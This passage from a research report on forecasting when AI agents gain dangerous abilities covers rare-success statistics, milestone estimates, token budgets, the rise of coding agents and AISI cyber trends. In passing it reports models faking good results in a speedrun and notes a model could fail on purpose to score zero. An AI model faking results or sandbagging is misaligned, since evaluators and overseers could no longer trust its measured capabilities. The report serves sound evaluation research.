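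A forecaster who trusts only the ordering of models can still use part of the method. Suppose four models, ranked by cheap tests, complete a dangerous task in 0%, 0%, 1% and 6% of runs. A new model that ranks between the last two should succeed between 1% and 6% of the time. One that ranks above all four should succeed at least 6% of the time, but the ordering sets no upper limit. Testers can't use the ordering to predict how long the warning window will last, but they can use it to decide when a full test is worth running. Because pairwise rankings are wrong about one time in six, they should also test some models that appear to fall just short of needing one.

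Calendar time and success rates also remain meaningful. A forecaster can choose a level on an easy-to-run test and record, for many past tasks, how many months passed between the first model to reach that level and the first agent to complete the task. If the gap was usually six to twelve months, that range would be a usable estimate of lead time, regardless of what a point on the test means.

### Choosing among the measures

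When a task has a known blocking step, testing that step is the best choice because it has the simplest relation to end-to-end success. When nobody knows where the difficulty lies, evaluators can use rankings that are easy to produce to decide when to run full tests, and can score individual steps to see whether the remaining errors are becoming rarer. General scores are more useful for planning a year ahead than for deciding whether a particular model is safe.

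| Measure | Lead time | Cost | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per step | Long if errors fall steadily; none if one step blocks the task | High, because someone has to mark the steps of long runs | Small errors in the forecast become large errors in success |
| Blocking step tested alone | From the first rare success at that step | Moderate, with hundreds of short runs | The agent may find a way around the step |
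| Probability of a known solution | Can rise while success is near zero, but gives no date | Low once a solution exists | Ignores other correct routes and the agent's own mistakes |
| General score converted to task success | About a year for coding agents | Low if test scores are already public | Needs some early successes, and depends on elicitation and the choice of scale |
| Fine-tuned weaker model | Up to four times the training compute, in some cases | High, because it needs example solutions and training | Untested on long agent tasks, and may create the dangerous ability |
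| Short questions chosen to match an agent test | None shown for later generations | At most about $12 per model, after full tests of a dozen or so models | Too imprecise near zero, and may track unrelated skills |

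## How many attempts it takes to see a rare success

Several of these measures depend on someone observing an agent's first successes, which are easy to miss. If an agent completes a task in 1% of its runs, the precursor exists, but testers who run it ten times have only about a 10% chance of seeing it succeed.

If an agent's true success rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent runs all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten runs, that chance is 5% when *p* is 26%, so after ten failures a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 26%. For larger tests, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. An agent with a true rate of 1% therefore needs about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

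The table converts these limits into time, using the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported. The last two columns show how early testers can rely on seeing at least one success, measured as time before the 50% level.

| Number of runs | True rate at which one success is 95% likely | Notice, constant hazard rate | Notice, Weibull, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 0.7 months | 1.2 months |
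| 10 | 26% | 3.5 months | 5.8 months |
| 30 | 9.5% | 6.3 months | 10.6 months |
| 100 | 3.0% | 8.4 months | 14.1 months |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.8 months | 16.4 months |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 11.0 months | 18.4 months |

Assuming a constant hazard rate, ten runs give reliable notice only 3.5 months ahead, while 300 runs give about ten months. Going from 300 to 1,000 runs adds only about five more weeks.

New models arrive every few months, so 3.5 months may cover only one release. Suppose successive models succeed 1%, 12% and 39% of the time, as they would if each model's horizon were 2.2 times the previous one's. If testers run the 12% model ten times, they have a 28% chance of seeing no success, and their first success would then probably come from the 39% model.

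Tests of long tasks are often this small. In the simulated corporate attack The Last Ones, AISI gave Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten runs each, and three older models only five each at the full token budget. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of 45%. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* also used five runs per task, and counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two succeeded. Excluding lucky successes this way is sensible for comparing models, but it hides precursors, because the rule would miss an agent with a 10% success rate 92% of the time.

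Spreading the runs over many tasks doesn't solve the problem. If an agent fails ten times at each of 30 tasks, its average success rate over those tasks is probably below 1%. But it could still have a 26% chance of completing one particular task and no chance at the others.

A rare success gives only a rough estimate of the true success rate. One success in 300 runs is compatible with a rate anywhere from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54. The date when the rate will reach 50% can be estimated more precisely, because under a constant hazard rate the time horizon needs only a few doublings to cover that whole range. If the hazard rate is constant for the task, that date would be between 9 and 14 months away.

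### What 300 runs cost

The price of a run depends on the task. AISI spent an average of about $10 per run on its short cyber tasks, with a limit of 50 million tokens, so 300 runs would cost about $3,000. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* cites an AISI price of roughly $85 for a 100-million-token run on a simulated network, or about $25,000 for 300. An earlier estimate of $12,500 per attempt for Mythos Preview was far too high because it priced every token as text the model writes, when much of the budget goes on text it reads, which is cheaper. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6's best run took around ten hours. At that length, 300 runs would take four months one after another, although testers can run many at once.

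Research tasks cost more because the agent's experiments also cost money. METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR allowed up to $10,000 in computing and operating costs per run. At that limit, ten runs would cost $100,000 and 300 runs would cost $3 million.

Testers can spend less by stopping at the first success. An agent with a true success rate of 10% would need ten runs on average, so testers would need all 300 only if the agent almost never succeeded. They also have to check each success. In the speedrun, apparent gains by GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise, and models sometimes faked good results. If an automatic check wrongly passes 1% of failures, 300 runs will produce about three false successes, which is as many real successes as an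 agent with a 1% success rate would have.

Even 300 failures in a row are weak evidence of safety when failed attempts have few consequences, because the true success rate could still be 1%, which may already be dangerous. To show that 100 attempts carry less than a 1% risk of any success, testers would need about 30,000 failures in a row.

### Estimating the whole from its parts

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways to estimate a low success rate with fewer attempts. One, the milestone method, divides a task into ordered subtasks and starts the agent at the beginning of each, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. Multiplying the subtask success rates gives an estimate for the whole task.

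Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each 30% of the time, which makes its overall success rate 0.8%. It would take about 370 full runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one complete success. Testing each milestone separately ten times takes only 40 short runs and has an 89% chance of producing at least one success at every milestone, which is enough to estimate an overall success rate above zero.

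*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on ten tasks, most of them from GAIA. GPT-4o, or GPT-3.5 on easier tasks, attempted each whole task 100 times and each milestone 100 times. When a run counted as a success only if it passed every milestone in order, the estimates were accurate for nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer mattered, the true success rate fell outside the estimate's margin of error on seven tasks, and the method consistently underestimated it. The agents had reached right answers by skipping milestones or completing them in a different order.

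The tasks were chosen to suit the method, so the error could be larger on a cyber operation with many possible routes. Højmark and colleagues also could only use tasks on which 100 runs gave a usable estimate of the true success rate, so their experiment doesn't show how large the error is at success rates of 1 in 1,000, where the method would be most useful.

The second method, expert best-of-N, uses human guidance. At each step, the model produces several possible next actions, ranked by how probable it considers them, and an expert picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks the option in position *i*, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by

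1 / (*i*(*i* + 1))

The factor is 1/2 for the first option, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. So if a task has ten steps and the model's first choice is right every time, the method still estimates a success rate of 1 in 1,024. In the tests by Højmark and colleagues, the method underestimated the success rate on every task, and its estimates had little relation to the true rates. The estimates are therefore a poor basis for a safety decision, but the expert's choices may still be useful as a record of where the model needed help, and they can uncover abilities that unaided runs would rarely show.

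Both methods tend to underestimate, so full runs are well worth paying for when the estimate is high and may still be worth paying for when it is low.

### When every milestone fails

The milestone method's results are harder to interpret when the agent passes no milestones. In one of Phuong and colleagues' four-milestone tasks, two early Gemini models failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated how many attempts an agent with such a record could make while its risk of completing the task stayed below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. They counted each try at one milestone as an attempt.

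If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record covers at least 169 attempts. Tests of complete runs alone would need about 60,000 consecutive failures to support the same conclusion. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed after a failure, the same record covers only 10 attempts.

The difference is large because an agent that keeps its progress doesn't need to pass all four milestones in a row. Suppose an agent passes each milestone on 8.8% of attempts, which is compatible with the record. It would pass all four without a failure only once in about 17,000 runs, but if it could keep its progress and retry from there, it would finish after an average of 45 attempts. An intruder who keeps access to each machine while trying to reach the next is closer to the agent that keeps its progress.

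Both figures assume that no other route exists, and that the agent is at least as likely to pass a milestone from the prepared starting point as in a real attempt. The test checks neither assumption, and the first failed in most of Højmark and colleagues' tasks.

### Sampling until something works

When attempts take little compute and a computer can check them, testers can measure very low success rates directly. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, which samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to a limit of about 100,000 tries. It estimates the success rate as the number of correct answers divided by the number of tries.

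With this method, they found that small models which would score zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and that success rates rose steadily with model size. They trained models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller ones to predict the largest one's score on a programming test before training it. The prediction was off by 0.05%. Their formula has the same shape as the constant-hazard curve, with the horizon growing as a power of the number of parameters.

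On some tasks, however, success rose faster than the formula predicts. Hu and colleagues called this accelerated emergence and concluded that it isn't explained by errors compounding over several steps. A forecaster who fitted the formula to small models on such a task would predict that the ability would appear later than it does, even if they had measured very low success rates precisely.

The method is also too expensive for most agent tasks. At $85 a run, 100,000 runs on a simulated network would cost $8.5 million. The method is more practical for a blocking step that an agent can attempt in a minute or two. An estimate based on one success is noisy, which is a bigger problem when testers care about one operation than when they average over many questions.

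Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare outputs without waiting for them to occur. They wrote many different requests for the same dangerous information and calculated how likely each was to get it from the model. They used the ten highest probabilities in a small sample to estimate the highest in a much larger one. In effect, they measured how much the highest probability rose between 100 requests and 1,000, and used that to predict the highest among 100,000.

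Forecasts of the best of 90,000 requests, made from samples of 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all tests of dangerous requests, the forecasting method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The forecasting method assumes that future requests resemble the sample, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal. It also relies on only ten values, few enough for chance to affect the forecast.

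None of the experiments involved a long task. To apply the idea to agents, testers could try many prompts or starting positions and estimate the highest success rate they would find among a much larger number. But they would have to run an agent many times from each starting position to measure its success rate, whereas Jones and colleagues could often calculate a probability by having the model read a known answer once.

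### Zeros that more runs cannot fix

This arithmetic assumes that the agent could succeed under the conditions of the test. Weak elicitation can reduce its success rate to zero, and then no number of runs will reveal the ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. A thousand runs limited to 10 million tokens each would probably all have failed, and the formula would have put the true success rate below 0.3%.

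AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time the task takes a person, or somewhat more slowly. The 20-hour Last Ones needed 30 million tokens. Extrapolating from that figure gives at least 130 to 240 million tokens for a 160-hour operation, while AISI's broader trend implies billions of tokens for a week's work. At the price of the network runs, a run of a billion tokens would cost about $850, and 300 such runs would cost about $255,000.

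Too small a token budget can hide as much progress as occurs in the entire warning window. On AISI's short cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the frontier's 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14. That is 2.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget, so tests with the smaller one understated both capability and its rate of improvement.

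Larger token budgets don't always help much. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added an average of 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points. Letting models submit more than one answer added between 6 and 17 points on each of five benchmarks.

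Feedback sometimes mattered even more. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, extra submissions added 25 points when testers told the model whether each answer was correct and 9 points when they didn't. Attackers often get this kind of feedback, because a stolen password either works or doesn't, so a cyber test without it may underestimate the agent. Someone choosing a line of research gets no such feedback, so a test that provides it may overestimate the agent.

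These are average gains on tasks that models could often do already, so they can't be added to a score of zero. They also came from simple, general methods, and an attacker who built tools for one particular operation might gain more. The newest model isn't always the right one to test, because AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the set. A model that failed on purpose would also score zero.

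### What to report beside "0 successes"

Opus 4.6 completed The Last Ones in 0 of 10 runs, but its true success rate could have been as high as 26%. Each run had up to 100 million tokens. The model completed 16 of the attack's 32 steps on average and 22 in its best run, and AISI's later analysis found that it was still making progress at the token limit. Readers given these details along with the 0 in 10 result would be much less surprised by a successor that finished the attack.

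If a task needs more tokens than any budget tested, the success rate stays flat at zero, and testers who look for a plateau, as they often do, may wrongly conclude that the budget was large enough. They therefore need to examine partial progress and how each run ended. An agent that was still advancing when its tokens ran out needs a larger budget, while one that spent half its tokens repeating the same failed command may need different tools or may lack the skill.

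| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Runs per task, and the highest true rate they allow | Ten failures and 300 failures both appear as 0% |
| Token and time limits, and how many runs reached them | More runs can't reveal a success that the limit prevents |
| Furthest milestone in each run, and whether progress was still rising at the limit | An average can hide one run that nearly finished |
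| Tools, prompts, submissions allowed and feedback given | A real user may have more help than the test allowed, or less |
| Results on an easier version in the same setup | Failure there too may point to broken tools or a faulty scorer |
| Whether failures erase progress, and how many attempts a real user could make | The same record may cover 169 attempts or only 10 |

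## What the rise of software-engineering agents shows

Programmers use AI agents all day, so somebody usually notices when an agent first succeeds at a new kind of software task. This makes software engineering the best-documented case of agents going from succeeding rarely to succeeding usually, and a test of whether the warning signs came early enough to be useful.

### From 2% to 80% in two years

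In March 2023, a developer released Auto-GPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop and let it set its own subtasks. It became famous within weeks, although it often repeated the same actions without making progress. Auto-GPT showed that putting a model in a loop was easy, but that models were not yet reliable enough to benefit much from it. Nobody had a score for tracking how that reliability changed over time.

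In October 2023, a team led from Princeton University released SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 problems that users had reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A model solves a problem if its changes to the code pass a set of automatic tests. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 45 problems, or 1.96%. Two years later, agents were solving most of a cleaned-up version of the benchmark (Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* gives GPT-5's score from August 2025). By 2026, the best agents had nearly reached the maximum score.

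| Date | Result | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Claude 2: 1.96% | All 2,294 problems, no tools |
| March 2024 | Devin: 13.86% | A quarter of the problems, agent with tools |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o: 33.2% | Verified set of 500 problems |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded: 49% | Verified set |
| August 2025 | GPT-5: 74.9% | Verified set |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: 80.9% | Verified set |

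Claude 2's 1.96% was a poor measure of what models of the time could do, because Claude 2 had to write its changes without exploring the project or running any code. In spring 2024, the Princeton team released SWE-agent, software that gave a model commands for searching, editing and testing. GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.3% of the problems without it and 12.5% with it. This improvement didn't require a new model, so an observer who waited for the next release would have missed it. Devin, an agent from the start-up Cognition, had reached a similar level a few weeks earlier.

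The next jump came partly from a change in the benchmark. OpenAI made the Verified set by paying programmers to remove unclear problems and faulty tests. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of that set but only 16% of the original benchmark, so most of the apparent gain since Devin came from better problems.

Even with these complications, agents went from rarely to usually succeeding in about a year, passing through several visible stages. The constant-hazard formula, with that period's seven-month doubling time, would have given 17 months. Better agent software and the cleaner problem set probably explain much of the difference. As Christiano's view predicts for a field with heavy investment, no single model went from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The record does little to test Yudkowsky's view, which allowed for either stagnation or a leap in coding tools.

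### Could anyone have forecast it?

Someone with only the scores published by August 2024 could have made a reasonable forecast for August 2025. On the original benchmark, scores had risen from 2% to 16% in ten months. Adding the same number of percentage points per month to GPT-4o's 33.2% gives 50%. Multiplying the odds of success at the same monthly rate instead gives 88%. GPT-5's 74.9% fell between the two. These forecasts were made in hindsight, but they use no information from inside the AI companies.

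Two forecasts were somewhat too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, predicted that agents would reach 85% on the Verified set by the middle of that year, but the best score in August was about ten points lower. The forecasters who compared six prediction methods in 2025 expected the best agents to reach 87% by early 2026, about six points above Claude Opus 4.5's score in November 2025.

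General impressions were a worse guide. In August 2025, Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* described GPT-5 as uneventful. Earlier that year, the same blog's *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had argued that METR's trend was evidence against the most aggressive forecasts. The companies building the models were more optimistic. Late in 2025, OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* that it expected systems to handle tasks of days or weeks "soon", but it is hard to hold OpenAI to that forecast without a date.

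### Why agents seemed to start working in December

Many programmers remember a sudden change, although scores climbed steadily. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, wrote in February 2026 that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes his example, a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a description in plain English. He said the same work would have taken him a weekend three months earlier. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he was dismissive of agents as recently as October but had come to think they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

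Other accounts partly agree. In *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, a developer estimated that agents had helped with 20% of his coding effort in August 2025 and about 60% early in 2026, but he counted two improvements, one in the summer and one in December and January. Willison noted that the public coding record of Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, was sparse from June to November and then picked up sharply. But Jordan Fisher, a programmer with more than 20 years' experience, had already written in *Why AI is accelerating, and why we have little time left* in 2025 that AI produced over 80% of his code.

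The benchmark shows no corresponding sudden change. Between GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in late November, the share of problems the leading agent failed to solve fell from 25% to 19%. METR's time horizon rose from about three and a half hours to just under five.

A modest improvement in reliability can still change what programmers do. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes 30. If the agent fails, the programmer does the job by hand. Delegating then takes an average of 66 minutes when the agent succeeds 40% of the time, 54 minutes at 60% and 36 minutes at 90%. A programmer who always picks the quicker method would switch from doing all such jobs by hand to delegating all of them as the success rate rose from 40% to 60%. Jobs differ in how long they take to check, so in practice programmers switch at different times, and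 someone like Fisher could switch months before Karpathy.

People who try agents only occasionally will also remember a jump in ability, because they never used the models in between. Several major releases came out between Karpathy's verdicts in October and December.

If this explanation is right, sudden usefulness is a late warning sign. Programmers in the example notice a change when the agent succeeds about half the time. For tasks that an attacker can easily retry, a 1% success rate may be dangerous, and agents would have passed that level long before anyone said they worked.

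### How much code does AI write?

The companies' own figures also rose quickly. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Both companies sell coding tools, and outsiders can't check either number.

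Even if the numbers are accurate, they measure adoption more than autonomy. A company can reach 80% with engineers who specify every change and correct it line by line, or with engineers who describe a feature and leave the agent to build it overnight. Increases near the top of the range are also hard to interpret. A rise from 80% to 95% might reflect a large gain in what agents can do alone, or a decision to use them for small edits too.

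By early 2026, these figures showed that AI had become a normal part of building AI, but they did not show how long a task an agent could finish without help.

### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial of AI coding tools with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

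The result came from developers using early-2025 tools on large projects. These were hard conditions for AI because the developers already knew the code well and had high standards for the finished work. The result measured human speed rather than how often AI could complete a task end to end, so it didn't show that autonomous coding was far away. Agents can slow people down shortly before they become useful. In the 60-minute example above, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time makes its user 10% slower, but a modest improvement would make it save time.

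The trial also weakens the evidence for a sudden change in December, because it showed that developers can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. METR put the trial's overestimate at 40 percentage points in its report on a later survey, which covered 349 technical workers and ran from February to April 2026. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times in March 2027. These answers describe a steady rise, but people may smooth out a jump when they look back over a year.

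There are good reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

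Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted on 14 January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. At the time, Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at just under five hours. Extrapolating the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, and she added a little in case progress had sped up.

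Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast on 5 March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. She gave less weight to METR's noisy estimate of a 12-hour time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 than to the model's results on individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. She now guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

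Simple arithmetic supports the revision. Ten more months at the old seven-month doubling time would take a 12-hour horizon to 32 hours, and METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months would take it to 82 hours. Because the horizon grows exponentially, her January range was also narrower than it looks in hours. Its 80th percentile was only 0.7 doublings above the median, which is less than three months of progress at the faster pace.

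A year earlier, she had erred in the opposite direction, overestimating scores on nearly every benchmark she forecast for 2025. Her January forecast may be impossible to check, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Cotra also raised a possibility that could shorten the warning for very long tasks. A month-long project usually breaks down into parts, unlike a one-hour debugging job, which is hard to divide among several people. If year-long projects are mostly collections of shorter ones, agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing the work and others carrying it out. She thought this probably wouldn't fully work, partly because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months.

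Whether an agent can complete a long project by splitting it into parts depends heavily on checking. Suppose a 160-hour project splits into two 80-hour parts, and an agent completes each part half the time. It then completes the whole project only 25% of the time. If a reliable test identifies each failure and the agent gets three tries at each part, the figure rises to 77%. Success on some enormous software projects, such as writing a C compiler, is easy to test, which may be why agents have managed them even though they seem far beyond the agents' measured horizons.

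Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50%-reliability time horizon of years or even decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. It predicts a 90% horizon of only hours or days on the same tasks.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry's claims, considers a 50% success rate too low a standard. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published after METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, he pointed out that there was plenty of room for improvement on the same tasks at 80% or 95% success, and that reliability had always been the main weakness of such systems. His objection is strong for a company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised, but it matters much less for an attacker who can try again or a developer with an automatic test that rejects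 bad work.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI's records of what its researchers ask agents to do are closer to real work than benchmarks, which use prepared tasks, and closer to the danger that most concerns METR. According to figures OpenAI published in November 2026, the agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

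If the hazard rate is constant, the first rise implies that the horizon doubled every 7.6 months, and the second implies every 7.3 months. Both are about half METR's latest pace. But the figures don't fit a constant hazard rate. With a constant rate, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks should mean 21% on the longer ones, but agents achieved 35%.

The Weibull formula, in which the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, can match both figures. Assuming typical task lengths of three and six hours, the March results give a *k* of 0.47 and a 50% horizon of 37 minutes, and the October results give a *k* of about 0.44 and a horizon of 2.3 hours. By these estimates, the horizon doubled every 3.7 months, almost exactly METR's pace. This is weak evidence for the faster pace, because a formula with two adjustable numbers will always fit two results,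 but it removes the apparent conflict between the two records.

The warning window depends much less on this choice. If *k* stays constant, its value doesn't affect the window when a forecaster works directly from success rates at a fixed task length. A success rate of 23% means that the number of surviving runs halved 2.1 times by the end of the task, and 46% means that it halved 1.1 times. A 1% success rate corresponds to 6.6 halvings, and 50% to one. If the number of halvings keeps shrinking at the same proportional rate as it did between March and October, the rise from 1% to 50% takes about 20 months. Forecasters can therefore avoid much of the argument about horizons by tracking one set of tasks over time.

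This estimate assumes that researchers gave agents similar work in March and October, which they probably didn't. OpenAI cautioned that changes in what people delegate could explain part of the improvement, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports. The effect could be large, because agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If a workload contained only these two kinds of task, and monitoring grew from 20% to 50% of it, overall success would rise from 36% to 52% even if the agents didn't improve.

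In September, OpenAI said researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could also bias the results in the other direction by hiding some real progress. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates for August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Tracking success rates separately for each kind of work would remove much of the bias.

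Some earlier successes also depended on people. The September report covered January to July and used an AI classifier to judge outcomes, leaving out uncertain cases. People had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A forecaster has to separate these from tasks the agent completed without help, since an agent operating outside its developer's control would get no such help.

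Ramez Naam, a technology writer, reads the same records as evidence that influential forecasts are badly wrong. He estimates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that extrapolations from benchmarks make this 80% horizon 33 times as long as it really is at OpenAI and 41 times as long as it is at Google, and that the original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100. He adds that the gap widened between June and October.

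Part of the gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and Naam notes that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. That alone could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Google has published figures for only one period, and four months of data from OpenAI are too few to establish a trend, especially when the mix of tasks was changing.

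Naam's low figure is also compatible with rapid progress on longer tasks. The Weibull curve that fits OpenAI's October results gives an 80% horizon of only about ten minutes, even though the same agents complete 46% of the tasks that take people two to four hours. Naam's figure matters to a manager deciding whether to stop checking the agents' work, but the 46% success rate is more relevant to someone who can easily discard failures. Naam acknowledged in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

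The same OpenAI report contains an early sign that agents may be starto contribute judgement, the step most likely to hold back automated research. Researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, one researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. Another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later-stage training and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. These are a few recollections rather than a measurement, but they are much like what we would expect to see if agents were beginning to succeed occasionally at this step.

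### What carries over to dangerous tasks

Software engineering agents went from their first scores to usually succeeding in about a year, which gave visible warning under unusually favourable conditions. News India Times' *The AI Folks Don't Seem to Understand Intelligence* points out that coding has plentiful training data, rapid feedback, and clear right and wrong answers, which keep small errors from compounding. These advantages help agents improve and help people see the improvement. They are much weaker when an agent has to evade the defenders of a real network, so progress there may be slower but will also be harder to follow.

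Public competition also revealed sooner what models could do. About six months passed between the first SWE-bench result and an agent that raised the same model's score ninefold, because many teams were trying to top the same leaderboard. Far fewer people build tools for testing whether an agent can sustain itself outside its developer's control, so the official score on such a test could stay low for much longer, then jump when somebody builds a good tool or borrows one from commercial software.

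The rise of coding agents is a precursor for some dangerous tasks, because much of the work in AI research and cyber operations is programming. If a model can suddenly handle longer software projects, that is a good reason to repeat dangerous-capability tests, even if the last results were all zero. The gains on other tasks may not be the same size. For example, time horizons are much shorter for visual computer use than for software.

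The largest difference is the number of attempts. If 1,000 programmers each give an agent one overambitious job a week, an agent that succeeds 1% of the time will produce about ten surprising successes every week, and some of those programmers will tell others. Testers who run a dangerous task ten times with the same agent will probably see none. Nobody openly attempts dangerous tasks for a living, so testers have to make the attempts themselves.

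## What cyber tests and the incidents of 2026 show

Thousands of users saw coding agents improve at work that people wanted done. Hacking is a harder case because the ability is dangerous in itself and few people test it. AISI was already measuring progress in hacking before the incidents of 2026, so it is possible to compare what a forecaster would have expected with what happened.

### A doubling time that was soon out of date

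AISI's method resembles METR's. AISI gives models self-contained tasks in which they must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It focuses on the 80% horizon and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date.

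In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Then it tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which "substantially exceeded both" trends. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

The size of the break is hard to measure because AISI ran out of difficult tasks. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time with the limit, and the sixth every time without it.

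Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. If it was on the trend, the 80% horizon would have grown from 16 minutes to about half an hour by May 2026 at the slower doubling time, or about 50 minutes at the faster one. Six tasks are a small sample, and they may happen to suit AI models. But even a true horizon of only four hours would be more than two doublings above the faster trend.

The February estimate had seemed reliable because it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and AISI's analysis of METR's software results gave 4.2 months. Such checks can show whether an estimate depends too heavily on one past model, but not whether the next model will follow the same trend.

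Forecasters who used the trend correctly predicted the direction of change but got the date wrong. Assuming a constant hazard rate, the rise from 1% to 50% success takes 22 months at the November pace and 13 months at the February pace. A 15-month programme of new defences that started at 1% success would therefore finish seven months before the 50% point on the first estimate and two months after it on the second. AISI made the February estimate internally, so an outsider with only the November figure would have counted on nine months more than the newer estimate allowed. The estimate nearly halved in three months, so it may well change again.

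### From no successes to success in every run

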